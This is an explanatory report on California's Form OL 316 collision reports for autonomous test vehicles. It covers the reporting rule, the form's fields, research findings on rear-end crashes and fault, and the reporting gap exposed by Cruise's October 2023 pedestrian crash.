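# California's autonomous vehicle collision reports (form OL 316) and their use in research

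## How the ten-day reporting rule and the public list worked

Companies testing autonomous vehicles on California's public roads reported their crashes to the state on Form OL 316, the "Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle". The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required the form from September 16, 2014 until April 28, 2026, when new rules replaced it with the crash report that companies file with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A company had ten days to file. The DMV withheld the first reports from the public until June 2015 and began posting reports on its website later that year. By January 9, 2026, it had received 915 reports, and researchers have used the collection to study how these vehicles crash.

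### Permits and driving modes

Senate Bill 1298, a 2012 law, gave the California DMV authority over autonomous vehicles and ordered it to write rules for their safe operation (California DMV, *Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2017). The DMV's first rules, in 2014, covered only testing with a driver in the car. Rules that took effect in April 2018 added testing without a driver and commercial use. The DMV can also restrict a company that already has permission. In November 2026, it barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

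The California DMV's *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern* lists three kinds of permit: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment. A safety driver is trained by the company and sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. For driverless testing, the company must certify that the vehicle can operate without a driver, as set out in the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). The California Code of Regulations defines deployment as operation by members of the public, or for sale, lease or paid transport, or any other commercial use outside a testing program. Only the two testing permits carried the duty to file an OL 316, so a company did not have to file one when a robotaxi crashed while operating under a deployment permit.

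The rules also distinguish two driving modes. In the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*, as they stood before 2026, a vehicle is in autonomous mode when its technology "performs the dynamic driving task", with or without a person supervising. That task is all the real-time work of driving, such as detecting objects, planning maneuvers, steering and braking, but not choosing the destination. In conventional mode, a person in the driver's seat has active physical control and the technology is off.

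Under the rules, "manufacturer" includes anyone who installs autonomous technology in a vehicle that another company built, so Google had to report crashes of the Lexus SUVs it had fitted with sensors. The rules don't cover ordinary cars with driver assistance, because a person must drive or monitor them all the time.

### Section 227.48, clause by clause

One paragraph of the state's regulations, section 227.48 of Title 13, set out the reporting duty. Its last version, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, required a manufacturer to report when its vehicle was operating under either of the two testing permits and was "in any manner involved" in a collision. The duty applied regardless of fault, so a manufacturer had to report even when someone ran into its test car while it was stopped at a red light.

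The collision also had to be one "originating from the operation of the autonomous vehicle on a public road". The phrase is awkward, and a strict reader might take it to leave out a car that was merely parked. At least one company read it more broadly. In October 2024 a Toyota Camry turning into a parking stall in Sausalito scraped the bumper of a parked test car belonging to Woven by Toyota, and the company filed a California DMV *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* over the paint scratches. (A "public road", in these rules, includes a public parking lot.)

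The rule required a report of any collision that caused injury, death or property damage, however small the damage. An ordinary California driver in 2015 had to report an accident to the DMV only if property damage exceeded $750, according to the Associated Press story in Consumer Watchdog's *California DMV Reveals Details of Self-Driving Car Accidents*. The collection therefore includes many minor collisions that would not appear in the records for other cars, and anyone comparing the two has to allow for that.

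The reporting rule applied whether a person or the automated system was driving. In June 2021, a Waymo test driver was driving a Jaguar manually through San Francisco when a cyclist, trying to pass, fell between it and another car. The bicycle's front tire seems to have touched the Jaguar's rear wheel. The Jaguar had no damage, but the cyclist reportedly received treatment for possible head injuries, and Waymo filed a report with the California DMV. A count of OL 316s therefore includes crashes in which a person was driving.

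The regulation required the report "within 10 days" of the collision and did not specify business days, although the trade magazine BodyShop Business gave the limit as ten business days. Woven by Toyota's safety manager signed five days after the scrape in Sausalito, and Waymo's representative signed a week after the cyclist's fall.

The manufacturer had to identify everyone involved, by name and current address if available, and give "a full description of how the collision occurred". The section did not define "full" or require video or sensor data. It left every other reporting duty in place, including the SR-1, California's general accident form. The California DMV's *SR-1 Form Reporting* (2023) gave autonomous vehicle companies their own checkbox for that form.

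The rule changed little in substance over its life. The original version, section 227.44, "Reporting Accidents", already had the ten-day limit and the same three triggers of property damage, injury and death. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) includes the full text. The next section required companies to file a separate annual report of disengagements (switches out of autonomous mode) and of the miles each car had driven in that mode.

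The state filed the rule on May 19, 2014, and it took effect on September 16. In its April 1, 2018 overhaul, the DMV moved the rule to section 227.48, previously used for vehicle registration, and replaced "accident" with "collision". Older papers may therefore cite either section number. A 2021 change introduced a newer edition of the form, and a March 2024 change let companies file through a web portal.

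### The form

The OL 316, the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, had three pages and six numbered sections. WeRide, an autonomous vehicle developer, submitted one of the last reports the DMV received, about a crash in San Jose on March 30, 2026. The table shows what the form asked for and what WeRide entered.

| Section | What it asked for | WeRide's entries |
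|---|---|---|
| 1. Manufacturer | Company name, number in the testing program, address, telephone | WeRide Corp |
| 2. Vehicle 1, the test vehicle | Date, time and place; year, make, model, plate and identification number; moving or stopped in traffic; any pedestrian or cyclist involved; number of vehicles; driver; insurer; damage from none to major, with a diagram to shade | 11:46 a.m., Coleman Avenue; 2024 Nissan Ariya; stopped in traffic; two vehicles; minor damage to the rear bumper |
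| 3. Vehicle 2, the other party | Much the same, without the damage boxes and diagram | 2012 Chevrolet Colorado pickup, moving |
| 4. Injury, death, property damage | Names and addresses of people hurt or killed, and their role; damaged property and its owner; witnesses | Blank |
| 5. Accident details | Autonomous or conventional mode; the narrative; a page of checkboxes | Autonomous mode; a narrative of four short paragraphs; boxes for clear weather, daylight and a dry road |
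| 6. Certification | Name, title, signature and date, under penalty of perjury | The company's US general manager, March 31, 2026 |

According to the narrative, the Nissan was in autonomous mode and had stopped for a red light when the pickup failed to stop and hit it from behind. The test driver then disengaged the system. Both drivers moved to a nearby street, exchanged information and found a scratch on each bumper. Nobody reported an injury or called emergency services.

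The checkbox page, the part of the form best suited to statistics, has seven lists: weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions, the movement of each vehicle before the collision (18 options, from "stopped" to "traveling wrong way"), the type of collision (eight options) and "other associated factors" such as inattention, a blocked view or a traffic violation. Most of the lists have one column for each vehicle, and items marked with an asterisk require an explanation in the narrative.

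The form's checkboxes can mislead researchers. For the type of collision, WeRide ticked "rear end" in the column for its own car and "head-on" in the column for the pickup, presumably because the pickup hit with its front. A researcher who counted both columns would find a head-on crash that never happened. WeRide also left every associated factor blank, including "none apparent", although it wrote in its narrative that a driver who failed to stop caused the collision, so a blank on this form is not evidence that a factor was absent.

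The two mode boxes also do not show when a system went on or off, so if the driver took over just before a crash, only the narrative can show that. The Sausalito report has "conventional mode" ticked for a parked car, which strictly speaking fits neither definition. The form has no box for speed either. Waymo gave speeds in the narrative of its 2021 report, about 15 mph for the Jaguar and 19 mph for the cyclist.

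The company supplied all of this information. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* that the manufacturer fills in the OL 316 for a regulator and that the form is not a police record from the scene, though the manufacturer may attach a police report if one exists. The threat of perjury gives the manufacturer's certification some weight, but the certification does not independently confirm what happened.

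The form's layout stayed the same, which helps researchers. Waymo's 2021 report uses the February 2017 edition, and its sections and checkboxes match those on WeRide's 2026 form.

### How the reports became public

The DMV did not release the reports for the first nine months. It held that state law made collision reports confidential, and it rejected a public records request from the Associated Press (AP) on that ground. The AP argued that the department was misapplying the law and that people had an interest in how experimental cars were performing on their streets. On June 18, 2015, the DMV reversed its position. Its attorney, Roger Sato, wrote that it could release the factual information after blacking out drivers' personal details and other information such as insurance.

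That first batch contained six reports, five from Google and one from the parts supplier Delphi. All six crashes happened in Mountain View or Palo Alto, and no one went for treatment, according to the AP story that Consumer Watchdog reprinted. In four of Google's five crashes, the Lexus was driving itself. In the fifth, the Lexus had begun to brake for an Audi that had run a stop sign, and the person at the wheel took control just before the Audi hit. Delphi's car was waiting at an intersection. The companies usually blamed the other driver, but police confirmed investigating only the Delphi crash.

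The AP also tried to calculate an accident rate. Google's cars had been in four accidents in roughly the last 100,000 miles, compared with a national figure of about 0.3 property-damage-only crashes per 100,000 miles. Google replied that the national figure was too low because drivers leave as many as 5 million minor accidents a year unreported. That objection is fair, since the California rule counted even very small bumps. Four crashes are also too few to support a rate.

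Google counted more accidents than the state listed. RCR Wireless News' *DMV reports on self-driving car accidents* cites a May 2015 post by Chris Urmson, who led the project, that reported 11 minor accidents in six years and 1.7 million miles. The totals differ mostly because eight of the 11 happened before the reporting rule took effect. The DMV learned of those eight only in a call with Google in April 2015.

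Later that year the department put all nine reports it then had on its website, eight from Google and one from Delphi. Government Technology found that the test car had been stopped or slowing down every time, and that most of the crashes were rear-end collisions at intersections. The other vehicle's speed averaged 9.5 mph in the reports that gave it. In the worst crash, reported by Delphi, a car swerved over a concrete island and struck the stationary test vehicle at 25 to 30 mph. A DMV spokesperson, Jessica Gonzalez, said that the department could not take a stance on cause or fault and could "only take in the report". She believed that the nine reports were the first public data set on autonomous vehicle crashes.

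John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog welcomed the release but objected that the state was still "relying on the companies for their version of what happened". He had petitioned the DMV to require companies to provide video and technical data and to call the police after every crash. The DMV never added either requirement to section 227.48.

### One report, from crash to archive

The DMV promised an alert for each new report, which it expected to need five to ten days to redact. A crash on September 19, 2017, shows how this went in practice. A Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, General Motors' autonomous vehicle company, was waiting in autonomous mode at a light on 10th Street in San Francisco when a Ford Ranger behind it crept forward into its bumper. The Ranger's driver apologized and said he had been on his cell phone. Someone called the police, who declined to come because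 nobody was hurt.

Cruise had until September 29 to file its report on the crash between its Chevy Bolt and a Ford Ranger. Nearly two weeks after the crash, the DMV emailed a copy to Quimby, a trucking journalist who had signed up to receive the reports. Quimby printed the narrative in *Ford Ranger vs. autonomous Chevy Bolt plus other tales from California's DMV* (2017). The timing is consistent with a filing inside the limit and a few days of redaction. The copy described a damaged rear bumper and a dent in the lower edge of the Bolt's trunk door, but did not name the people in the Ranger or mention any damage to it. Quimby counted 41 reports since 2014, including this one.

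In early 2026 the DMV's page still listed the crash, as "GM Cruise September 19, 2017", but the department had archived the report itself. To read it, one had to email the department and give the manufacturer and the date.

### The list in early 2026

The same was true of every report from before January 1, 2019. For later crashes, the California DMV's page listed PDFs by company name and collision date, newest first. Each collision usually had one file, though a few had a second, such as a separate narrative. The titles did not show where a crash happened, which mode the car was in or whether anyone was hurt. Anyone who wanted to count the rear-end crashes among the 915 had to open the files.

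Alam and colleagues did this with a language model for 970 reports they collected on April 4, 2026, covering crashes from October 2014 to March 2026. They identified the manufacturer in 968, which took some care because companies had entered their names in different ways. Waymo LLC filed 424. Cruise filed 239 and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed 142, counting all variants of their names, so these three filed about 83 percent of the total. Another 21 came from Google's car unit, which later became Waymo. Apple filed 23 and Pony.ai filed 13.

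A company's collision count depends heavily on how many miles it drove under its testing permits, so a high count is not a sign of bad driving. The companies on the list have also changed over time. Cruise's last entry is for October 27, 2023. Of the 137 collisions that the DMV's page listed for 2025, Waymo reported 86, Zoox reported 41, and eight other companies reported the remaining ten.

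## What studies of the reports found about how autonomous vehicles crash

Researchers began analyzing OL 316 reports when there were only about two dozen. Their best-known finding, that other drivers tend to rear-end autonomous vehicles, has held up as the number of reports has grown. The finding's implications for blame and safety are harder to establish, partly because each team had to choose its own way of turning the PDFs into data.

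### From PDFs to a dataset

In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) studied 26 reports, few enough to read and sketch one by one. They mapped the crashes, drew the vehicles' paths and tabulated where each car was damaged. A shaded rear bumper on the form's diagram suggests that another vehicle hit the car from behind, but it could also mean that the car backed into something, so researchers have to check the diagram against the narrative.

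Later teams added information about the roads. For *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (2021), Sinha, Chand and colleagues converted the reports up to March 10, 2020 by hand and added road and land-use data from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025) covers 290 crashes from January 2019 to August 2022 and uses Google Street View to identify the slope, lanes, median and traffic controls at each site.

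El-Yabroudi, Pothuguntla and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Generative AI for Text Analysis of California Autonomous Vehicle Crashes OL316*, wrote a program that copies each PDF into one row of 41 fields and converts each set of checkboxes into a number, with −1 if nobody ticked a box. The program failed on four reports from 2019, which the team entered by hand. For 2014 to 2018, they used an existing hand-made dataset. The final dataset has 728 reports, running to September 2024. The autonomous vehicle had minor damage in 67 percent of them, moderate damage in 14 percent and major damage in 2 percent.

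In one study, the yearly count of reports peaked at 150 in 2022 and fell to 130 in 2023. The researchers credited better software and human drivers who had learned to share the road with autonomous vehicles, and they expected the decline to continue. But Cruise, which had filed a third of the reports they studied, had left the list by 2024, and the 2025 total was higher than their 2023 count.

The narratives take more work to analyze than the checkboxes. Boggs, Wali and Khattak, in *Exploratory analysis of automated vehicle crashes in California* (2020), counted how often phrases occurred in 113 reports. Alambeigi, McDonald and Tankasala, in *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020), used topic modeling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. More recent teams have mostly used language models. *An Augmented Dataset of Autonomous Vehicle Collisions in California*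 covers every collision reported from 2019 through 2024. Its downloadable table combines the contents of the DMV forms with geographic data from mapping software and details extracted by a language model. *Developing a Comprehensive Dataset and Categorization of Automated Vehicle Crashes*, a similar project at the University of California's transportation institute (UC ITS), ran until the end of 2025 and also included a manual review of the narratives.

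### Crashes just after a disengagement

A report can have the conventional mode box ticked even if the driver took over from the autonomous system only moments before the crash. For *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) read 256 reports from October 2014 to March 2020. Of the 88 crashes marked conventional, 31 involved a car that had been in autonomous mode immediately beforehand, according to their narratives. In many of these, the car did not move between the takeover and the impact, so the driver had little influence on the outcome. Goodall counted all 31 as autonomous, as two earlier studies had done with such crashes.

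Excluding the late takeovers affects some companies' rates much more than others'. It lowers the rate at which other vehicles struck Cruise's cars from behind by about a quarter, from 43.6 to 33.1 per million autonomous miles, but lowers Waymo's only from 10.4 to 10.2.

Alambeigi and colleagues instead put these crashes in a separate category. They read the narratives, classified each crash by discussion, and excluded those in which a person had been driving throughout. This left 96 crashes in autonomous mode and 18 during a transition. Favarò and colleagues listed six of their 26 crashes as "manually disengaged" and found none in which the system had switched itself off. A researcher who relies on the checkbox alone will attribute most such crashes to human driving, including any in which the driver took over because the system was having difficulty.

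### The 970 reports of Alam and colleagues

Alam and colleagues have analyzed the largest set of reports so far. They uploaded each PDF to ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking with a list of 25 questions, whose wording they had refined on random samples of reports. Most of the questions concerned information on the form: damage, injuries, driving mode, each vehicle's lane and movement, and the checkboxes on the last page. For three others, they instructed the model to look up the address online and find the number of lanes, the type of street, the speed limit and whether the street was likely to be busy at the time of the crash. A separate program then used fixed rules to sort the crashes into eight classes based on these answers.

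| Class of crash | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, with the autonomous vehicle stopped | 266 | 27.4% |
| Other or ambiguous | 212 | 21.9% |
| Sideways conflict at an intersection | 180 | 18.6% |
| Lane change or merge | 156 | 16.1% |
| Curbside or parked vehicle | 116 | 12.0% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 17 | 1.8% |
| Turn across another vehicle's path | 14 | 1.4% |
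| Low-speed stop or obstruction | 9 | 0.9% |

The top row covers only rear-end crashes in which the autonomous vehicle was stopped. The table has no class for rear-end crashes in which it was moving, so those must be counted in other rows. The 27.4 percent is therefore not comparable with the roughly 60 percent that earlier studies reported for all rear-end crashes.

Most of the crashes happened in ordinary conditions. Alam and colleagues found no notable problem with visibility or the road surface in 860 reports, 89 percent of those they studied. Most driving also takes place in ordinary conditions, so this figure doesn't show whether poor light makes a crash more likely. Abdel-Aty and Ding, in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), compared crashes in matched circumstances and found that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times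 as high for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. Their data combined California's reports with federal ones and included cars with only driver assistance.

### Missing and unreliable fields

Alam and colleagues could usually establish the broad type of crash but not the details of how it happened. The other vehicle's speed was missing from 88 percent of the reports and its lane position from 78 percent. The autonomous vehicle's speed and lane position were each missing from 76 percent. In 52 percent, the damage to the other vehicle was not described. Even with the online searches, the model could not establish how busy the street was in 78 percent of cases, or how many lanes it had in half of them.

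Missing entries can also distort analyses of crashes. In *Automated vehicle collisions in California* (2020), Das, Dutta and Tsapakis used a statistical method to sort 151 crashes into six clusters. According to the summary in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), unknown values in several fields were a defining feature of at least three clusters. Those clusters may reflect how people filled in the form as much as how the cars crashed.

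A bigger problem for the 970-report study is that its vehicle-movement fields were inconsistent in 686 reports, or 71 percent. Alam and colleagues attributed 515 of these cases to either a conflict within the report or an error by their own program, without separating the two. They argue that ambiguous reports explain much of the inconsistency. They may be right, but they had no hand-coded sample to check the model against, so it is unclear how much ambiguous reports explain. The class counts are also uncertain because the sorting rules use the movement fields.

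Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, did check accuracy, but on federal crash reports and with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The federal reports record many facts both in structured fields and in the narrative, so Jang had the model code the narratives with the fields hidden, then compared its answers with the fields. The model correctly identified the type of crash 74 percent of the time and which vehicle struck the other 87 percent of the time. But its errors on the second question leaned toward coding the autonomous vehicle as the one that was struck. Damage locations showed that the autonomous vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, and the model coded only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies describe the crashes, which influenced the model's coding even though its instructions were to use only the point of contact. These error rates may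 not apply to California's forms, but a similar bias in the 970-report data would make autonomous vehicles appear to strike others less often than they did.

### Who hit whom

The evidence about which vehicle struck the other and the evidence about who was at fault are not equally good. People often combine the two questions when they say that human drivers cause most of these crashes by hitting the autonomous vehicle from behind.

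Early studies and later data agree that in rear-end crashes, the other vehicle usually hits the autonomous one. Favarò and colleagues classed 62 percent of the 26 crashes they studied as rear-end collisions. The test vehicle ran into the car ahead in only one of them, and a person was driving it at the time. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* cites seven early studies, including one by Boggs and colleagues, that put the share of rear-end crashes at about 60 percent. Boggs and colleagues also found that rear-end crashes were more likely when the car was in autonomous mode.

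El-Yabroudi and colleagues review several studies of later reports. Lee and colleagues found that 51.9 percent of crashes from 2019 to 2021 were rear-end crashes and, like Boggs and colleagues, linked this type of crash to autonomous mode. The mode made no notable difference to sideswipes, injuries or the level of damage. Ghorai and colleagues studied only crashes from 2019 to 2022 in which the automated system was active and found that 65.8 percent were rear-end crashes.

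The most direct measure comes from Jang's federal data, which covers driverless vehicles across the country from 2021 to 2024. In rear-end crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, autonomous vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, a ratio of 0.121. For human drivers as a group the ratio is 1, since every rear-end crash between two of them has one driver who strikes and one who is struck. Waymo accounts for most of the crashes. Excluding Waymo, the ratio is similar, at 0.143, but the remaining sample is small, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.45.

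### Who was at fault

Fault is a legal judgment, and the OL 316 had no field for it, so researchers have inferred it from the narratives. Favarò and colleagues judged the autonomous vehicle not at fault in 22 of 26 crashes (85 percent). In the dataset of Alam and colleagues, the other road user is blamed in 804 of 970 reports (83 percent), the autonomous vehicle in 136 (14 percent) and the road or surroundings in 28. The remaining two are unclear.

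The two shares are close, but both rest on the companies' own narratives, so Alam and colleagues describe their figures as reported attribution, not as the truth about who was responsible. Their program rated the evidence for blame as "strong" in 97 percent of reports, which shows only that the narratives make clear whom the company blamed.

El-Yabroudi and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the narratives of the 114 crashes with moderate or major damage and asked who was at fault in most of the crashes. All three chatbots answered that it was the other drivers. These answers are not independent, because they were all based on the same accounts written by the companies.

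Even if the attributions are all correct, rear-end crashes into stopped cars account for at most 266 of the 804 crashes blamed on other road users. Some of the rest will be rear-end crashes into moving cars, and the others are different kinds of crashes. In the chatbots' answers about the moderate crashes, some drivers ran red lights, failed to yield, changed lanes unsafely or pulled out of parking spaces. The companies do mostly blame other drivers, as is popularly claimed, but the claim overstates how many of those drivers came from behind.

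### Why a high share need not mean a high rate

Favarò and colleagues compared their 62 percent with a national figure of about 30 percent for conventional vehicles. Both figures are shares of crashes, so they cannot establish that an autonomous vehicle is twice as likely to be hit from behind. This table uses invented figures to show why.

| Invented figures: crashes per million miles | Human-driven fleet | Autonomous fleet |
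|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 3 | 3 |
| All other crashes | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |
| Share hit from behind | 30% | 60% |

In this example, other drivers hit both fleets from behind equally often per mile. The share of rear-end crashes doubles in the autonomous fleet only because it has fewer crashes of every other kind. Favarò and colleagues similarly suggested that the technology was good at preventing other crashes, leaving rear-end crashes as the main type to solve. Their percentages are equally consistent with a real increase in the rate of rear-end crashes, so telling the two explanations apart requires mileage data.

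Goodall used the reports up to March 2020 to compare how often autonomous and human-driven cars were struck from behind. The rate was 17.2 times per million miles for autonomous vehicles and 3.6 for human-driven cars. The human figure came from a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers, so it included small bumps that nobody would report. In those years, autonomous vehicles therefore had a higher rate of these crashes per mile, as well as a larger share of them among all their crashes.

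Much of the gap may come from where the companies tested. The volunteers' rate rose to 7.6 in business and industrial areas, the setting closest to Waymo's testing around Mountain View, and Waymo's rate of 10.4 was not significantly different from that. Cruise's rate of 43.6 was far above the volunteers' urban rate of 6.6. But the urban rate was based on only about five crashes, and few cities are as dense as San Francisco, where Cruise tested, so Goodall could not rule out that traffic also explained Cruise's rate.

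Newer data suggests a pattern close to the invented example. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports that other drivers rear-ended the Waymo cars at a rate 40 percent lower than they did human-driven ones, and that Waymo's rate for all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower. If both figures cover the same set of crashes, the share in which someone rear-ended the car was nearly twice as high for Waymo as for human drivers, even though the rate was lower.

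Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of all crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The driverless share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For turns across another vehicle's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. The second result is less certain because the federal fields can't be used to check how accurately the language model recognized those turns.

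### Whether unexpected braking contributed

A driver who rear-ends an autonomous vehicle may be at fault and still have been surprised by its behavior. Journalists who watched early demonstrations described the cars' movements as unsteady, and others noted that the cars stop completely at stop signs and before turning right on red, where many human drivers roll through.

Goodall tested whether sudden braking explained the excess by separating cars that were moving when another vehicle hit them from cars that had stopped. Sudden braking should produce an excess mainly among moving cars, but the excess was mainly among stopped ones. Moving autonomous vehicles had 8.4 such crashes per million miles, not significantly different from the volunteers' 6.9 in urban areas and 6.5 in business areas. Stopped autonomous vehicles had 8.9 per million miles, compared with 1.8 for the volunteers in business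 areas and none in urban areas. Goodall concluded that if the cars' behavior contributes to these crashes, the cause is more likely to be when and where they stop than how sharply they slow down.

One weakness of this test is that the form recorded whether the car was moving or stopped but not how long it had been stopped, so a car that braked hard and came to rest a second before the impact counts as stopped. The result also depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. About half of the autonomous vehicles in Goodall's rear-end crashes had stopped, compared with 18 percent of the volunteers' cars. Jang found a similar share for driverless vehicles, 52 percent, but the figure for human-driven cars in police-reported crashes was 65 percent. Against that baseline, autonomous vehicles are not stopped unusually often when someone hits them.

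Alam and colleagues favor an explanation close to Goodall's, in which the autonomous vehicle stops cautiously or lawfully and the driver behind does not expect it. Their data can't test this explanation because three-quarters of the reports omit the autonomous vehicle's speed. Right turns on red would be worth studying, since Goodall noticed that many of the autonomous vehicles were turning right when another car hit them. But the volunteer study had no comparable figures for human drivers making that turn.

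## What the reports leave out

The reports omit crashes that companies did not have to report, and the form does not collect miles driven. Better software for reading the PDFs cannot recover this missing data. These gaps became more important after 2022, as commercial robotaxi service grew and more of California's autonomous driving took place outside the ten-day rule.

### Crashes under a deployment permit

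The California DMV's Section 227.48 required collision reports only under the two testing permits, so a company could run the same kind of car on the same streets and have to file an OL 316 for one crash but not for another.

The most serious crash in Cruise's history fell outside the rule. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, traveling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

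In early 2026, the California DMV's list had Cruise entries for September 27, October 6 and October 27, 2023, but none for October 2. According to a footnote in an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state, the company concluded that it did not have to file an OL 316 for the October 2 crash because the car was operating under Cruise's deployment permit. It instead sent the DMV an SR-1, the general accident form, which has no narrative. Cruise seems to have read the rule correctly, since San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, also lists crash reporting as a condition of testing permits but not of commercial ones.

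Cruise did have to report the crash to NHTSA, because the agency's Standing General Order applies to both testing and commercial service. The table shows when the two agencies received the written reports and the full video.

| Date in 2023 | Recipient | What Cruise provided | Dragging included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3 | NHTSA | First written report | No |
| October 3 | NHTSA | Full video, sent after a briefing | Yes |
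| October 10 | NHTSA | Second written report, stating that there were no updates | No |
| October 13 | DMV | Full video | Yes |
| November 3 | NHTSA | Third written report | Yes |

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and, in a separate order, its permit for driverless testing. One of its grounds was that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement at a meeting on October 3. The DMV had learned of it from another government agency. According to Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise, the company had probably played the full video at the meeting, but connection problems may well have kept officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The firm did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators.

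The amount of driving outside the rule was growing quickly by then. Before December 2022, driverless passenger service averaged less than 10,000 miles per three-month period, according to *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry passengers. From March to May 2024, it exceeded two million miles. Driverless testing totaled 552,895 miles in the entire year from December 2023 to November 2024, according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025). At least 1.4 million of the March-to-May passenger service miles must therefore have been outside the testing program.

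When a company moves cars from testing to commercial service, its count of OL 316s falls even if the cars crash just as often, which affects any trend a researcher draws from the reports. The recent reports are also a poor guide to how robotaxis crash with nobody at the wheel, because a safety driver was in the car for about 88 percent of the test miles in that year.

### Reports to the Utilities Commission

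A robotaxi company needs permission from both the DMV and the CPUC, and it had to send the CPUC a copy of any OL 316 or SR-1. For commercial service, it also filed quarterly data that included mileage and the number of collisions in each census tract but didn't describe individual crashes. The CPUC posts these files on its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, with some fields blacked out because Waymo and Cruise claimed confidentiality. Waymo had to correct its figures for September to November 2023 because it had overcounted collisions and citations.

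In May 2023, four months before the pedestrian crash, the commission's staff proposed to close the gap. The CPUC's *CPED Staff Proposal* (2023) would have required a report modeled on the OL 316 for commercial vehicles, with the same ten-day limit, nearly the same checkboxes and a narrative. The commission would have posted the reports after removing personal information. If the plan had taken effect before October, Cruise would have had to write an account of the crash for public release.

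Cruise argued that companies should send the commission copies of their federal reports rather than a report modelled on the OL 316. Waymo at first supported using the OL 316 as a model but later supported Cruise's proposal. San Francisco's transport authorities wanted more information than either report would provide, and asked for the software version, the speed before the collision and whether a safety driver was present.

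The CPUC adopted Cruise's approach in November 2024, reasoning that the federal reports were at least as detailed and that companies should not have to report the same crash in several ways. Companies had to send unredacted copies and note which permit the car was using. The requirement covered only crashes that happened while a car was available for a ride, on its way to a passenger or carrying one, so it would not cover a crash on the way back to a depot with the service switched off.

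In December 2023, the CPUC also ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalized for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments about the October 2 collision. Cruise settled for $112,500 and agreed to provide collision reports to the commission. According to Claims Journal (2024), the amount was the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for its incomplete federal reports (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

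### Assembly Bill 3061

The legislature tried to extend the DMV's reporting system to deployed vehicles. Assembly Bill 3061 would have required manufacturers to report collisions and disengagements in autonomous mode from July 31, 2025, during both testing and commercial service. CalMatters' *AB 3061* (2024) summarizes the final version, which also required quarterly mileage summaries. From 2028, the DMV would have had to remove personal information and trade secrets from the reports and publish them within 90 days in a machine-readable format, so researchers would no longer have had to extract the data from PDFs.

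The bill's mileage data would also have been useful for calculating separate crash rates for autonomous driving with and without a test driver, since an amended text on LegiScan separates the miles driven each way. Unlike the OL 316 rule, though, the bill left out crashes in which a person was driving.

The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7, and the Assembly approved the final version 65 to 4 (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 27, 2024. The DMV's crash reporting rule did not cover deployed vehicles until the regulations of April 28, 2026, which also introduced mileage reports (California DMV, 2026).

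### The company's account and outside checks

Even when the rule applied, the public saw only the finished narrative, not how the company wrote it. Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise gives a rare account of that process, though for a federal report and not an OL 316. A paralegal drafted Cruise's first report to NHTSA on the pedestrian crash, and a deputy general counsel and the communications director had to approve it. The draft described the Nissan as "launching" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, and the revised version changed this to "deflecting." Nobody discussed whether to include the dragging. The paralegal said he did not know about it, although more than 100 employees had heard of it before that day's meetings with officials.

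NHTSA instructs companies to give details from before, during and after a crash, but some Cruise employees believed they had to describe only the collision itself. California's rule, which required only a description of how the collision occurred, is easier to read that way. An OL 316 on the October 2 crash would have been due by October 12, a day before the DMV received the full video, but it too might have left out the dragging. Researchers should therefore be cautious about using these narratives to study what a car did after the first impact.

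A police report can provide an independent account. San Francisco police used statements, video and physical evidence from the October 2 crash and concluded that the Nissan driver was "most at fault". They also cited the pedestrian, who had entered the crosswalk against the signal. These findings supported Cruise's claim that its car had not caused the initial collision, a point early news stories had got wrong. But police often do not attend minor crashes, such as the 2017 one in which the Ford Ranger rolled into Cruise's Bolt.

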